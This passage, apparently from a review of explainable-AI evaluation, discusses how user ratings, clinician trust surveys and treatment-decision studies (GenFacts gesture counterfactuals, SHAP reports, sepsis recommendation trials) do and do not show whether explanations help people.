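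Similar tests exist for agents that act in steps. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people had to work out an agent's goal from explanations of its behaviour. With one of the methods, they gave 213 right answers and 187 wrong ones, and took about as long on each kind.

### What ratings measure

Many studies test only whether people like an explanation. *GenFacts* (Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues, 2025) generates counterfactuals for a radar sensor that recognises hand gestures. If someone means to swipe right but moves the hand diagonally, the sensor may classify the gesture as a swipe up. The counterfactual shows a more horizontal movement that the sensor would have recognised correctly. The method generates this movement by searching the compressed codes of an autoencoder, starting from the average code of similar gestures in the target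 class.

Five evaluators marked a counterfactual as interpretable if it clearly corrected the gesture and showed how to adjust the movement. They found 90.4 per cent of GenFacts counterfactuals interpretable, 38.6 per cent of CoMTE's, and less than 10 per cent for each of four other methods. Seifi and colleagues attribute the result to more realistic movements, but realism can't be the whole reason. Multi-SpaCE passed their plausibility test more often than CoMTE (71.9 against 68.8 per cent), yet evaluators found only 5.5 per cent of its counterfactuals interpretable.

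The ratings suggest that people can tell from a GenFacts counterfactual what to change, which is part of what makes it actionable. To test whether the advice works, researchers could ask users to repeat the gesture after seeing the counterfactual and check whether the sensor then recognises it. Schlegel and Seidl warn that an overly complex or unrealistic counterfactual series could make users trust a system less.

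Doctors often rate explanations favourably. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read reports that combined SHAP values with text from a language model to explain how a network had classified heartbeats. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The paper describes the survey as formative feedback, not clinical validation. More trust is an improvement only if doctors trust the model less when it is wrong, and the survey did not measure whether they did.

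In interviews by Eini Porat and colleagues, three intensive-care clinicians reviewed examples of a model predicting heart rate. They called the model good and trustworthy whichever set of examples they saw, including a random one, so their general impressions of trust revealed little. Their specific comments were more informative. The INSIGHTS examples prompted remarks about a wider range of behaviour, and one clinician correctly noticed that the model relied heavily on the last three time steps. The clinicians also wanted to know which inputs had mattered for particular predictions.

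In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals liked the clear layout of SHAP charts, and many said the charts matched their clinical experience. However, a chart can match a doctor's expectations even if the model relies on something else. One clinician did not know what a SHAP value was. Participants also asked for a more dynamic view of measurements over time.

### Do explanations change decisions?

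AI advice can change what doctors do. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure for simulated patients with sepsis, then saw an AI's recommendation. They changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials. Some of the recommendations were deliberately unsafe, so a change was not always an improvement. This figure measures the influence of the advice but does not isolate the effect of explaining it. The physicians' initial prescriptions for the same patient also varied widely, which makes it hard to define a correct dose for scoring them.

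In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), twenty-four intensive-care clinicians thought aloud while considering AI recommendations for treating sepsis. Explanations made the AI seem more useful and made the clinicians more confident in their own decisions, but confidence can rise without decisions improving. Some clinicians ignored every recommendation, some accepted at least part of each one, and others accepted or rejected each one as a whole. A fourth group negotiated, following some parts of a recommendation and adjusting others.

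Negotiation, in which a clinician follows only part of a recommendation, is a problem for models that recommend treatment over time. If a model estimates the benefit of giving a fluid dose and a drug together, that estimate and the plan for later steps may not apply to a patient who receives only the fluid. The study concludes that such partial reliance could have unknown effects on treatment.

Participants in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024) thought clinicians would be more likely to accept a list of options than an instruction. One said a recommendation might prompt a second look at the patient but would not be enough to act on. Participants wanted simple displays, because intensive care is already demanding, but also enough detail to check the data behind a suggestion.

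*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compares critical-care physicians who see different kinds of AI information with physicians who see none. It records whether they choose the treatments the AI mentions, closely related treatments or others. The comparison with unaided physicians makes it possible to measure how much the advice changes treatment plans. To test whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers would also need to give the same advice with and without it, include some wrong advice, and have independent experts judge the plans.
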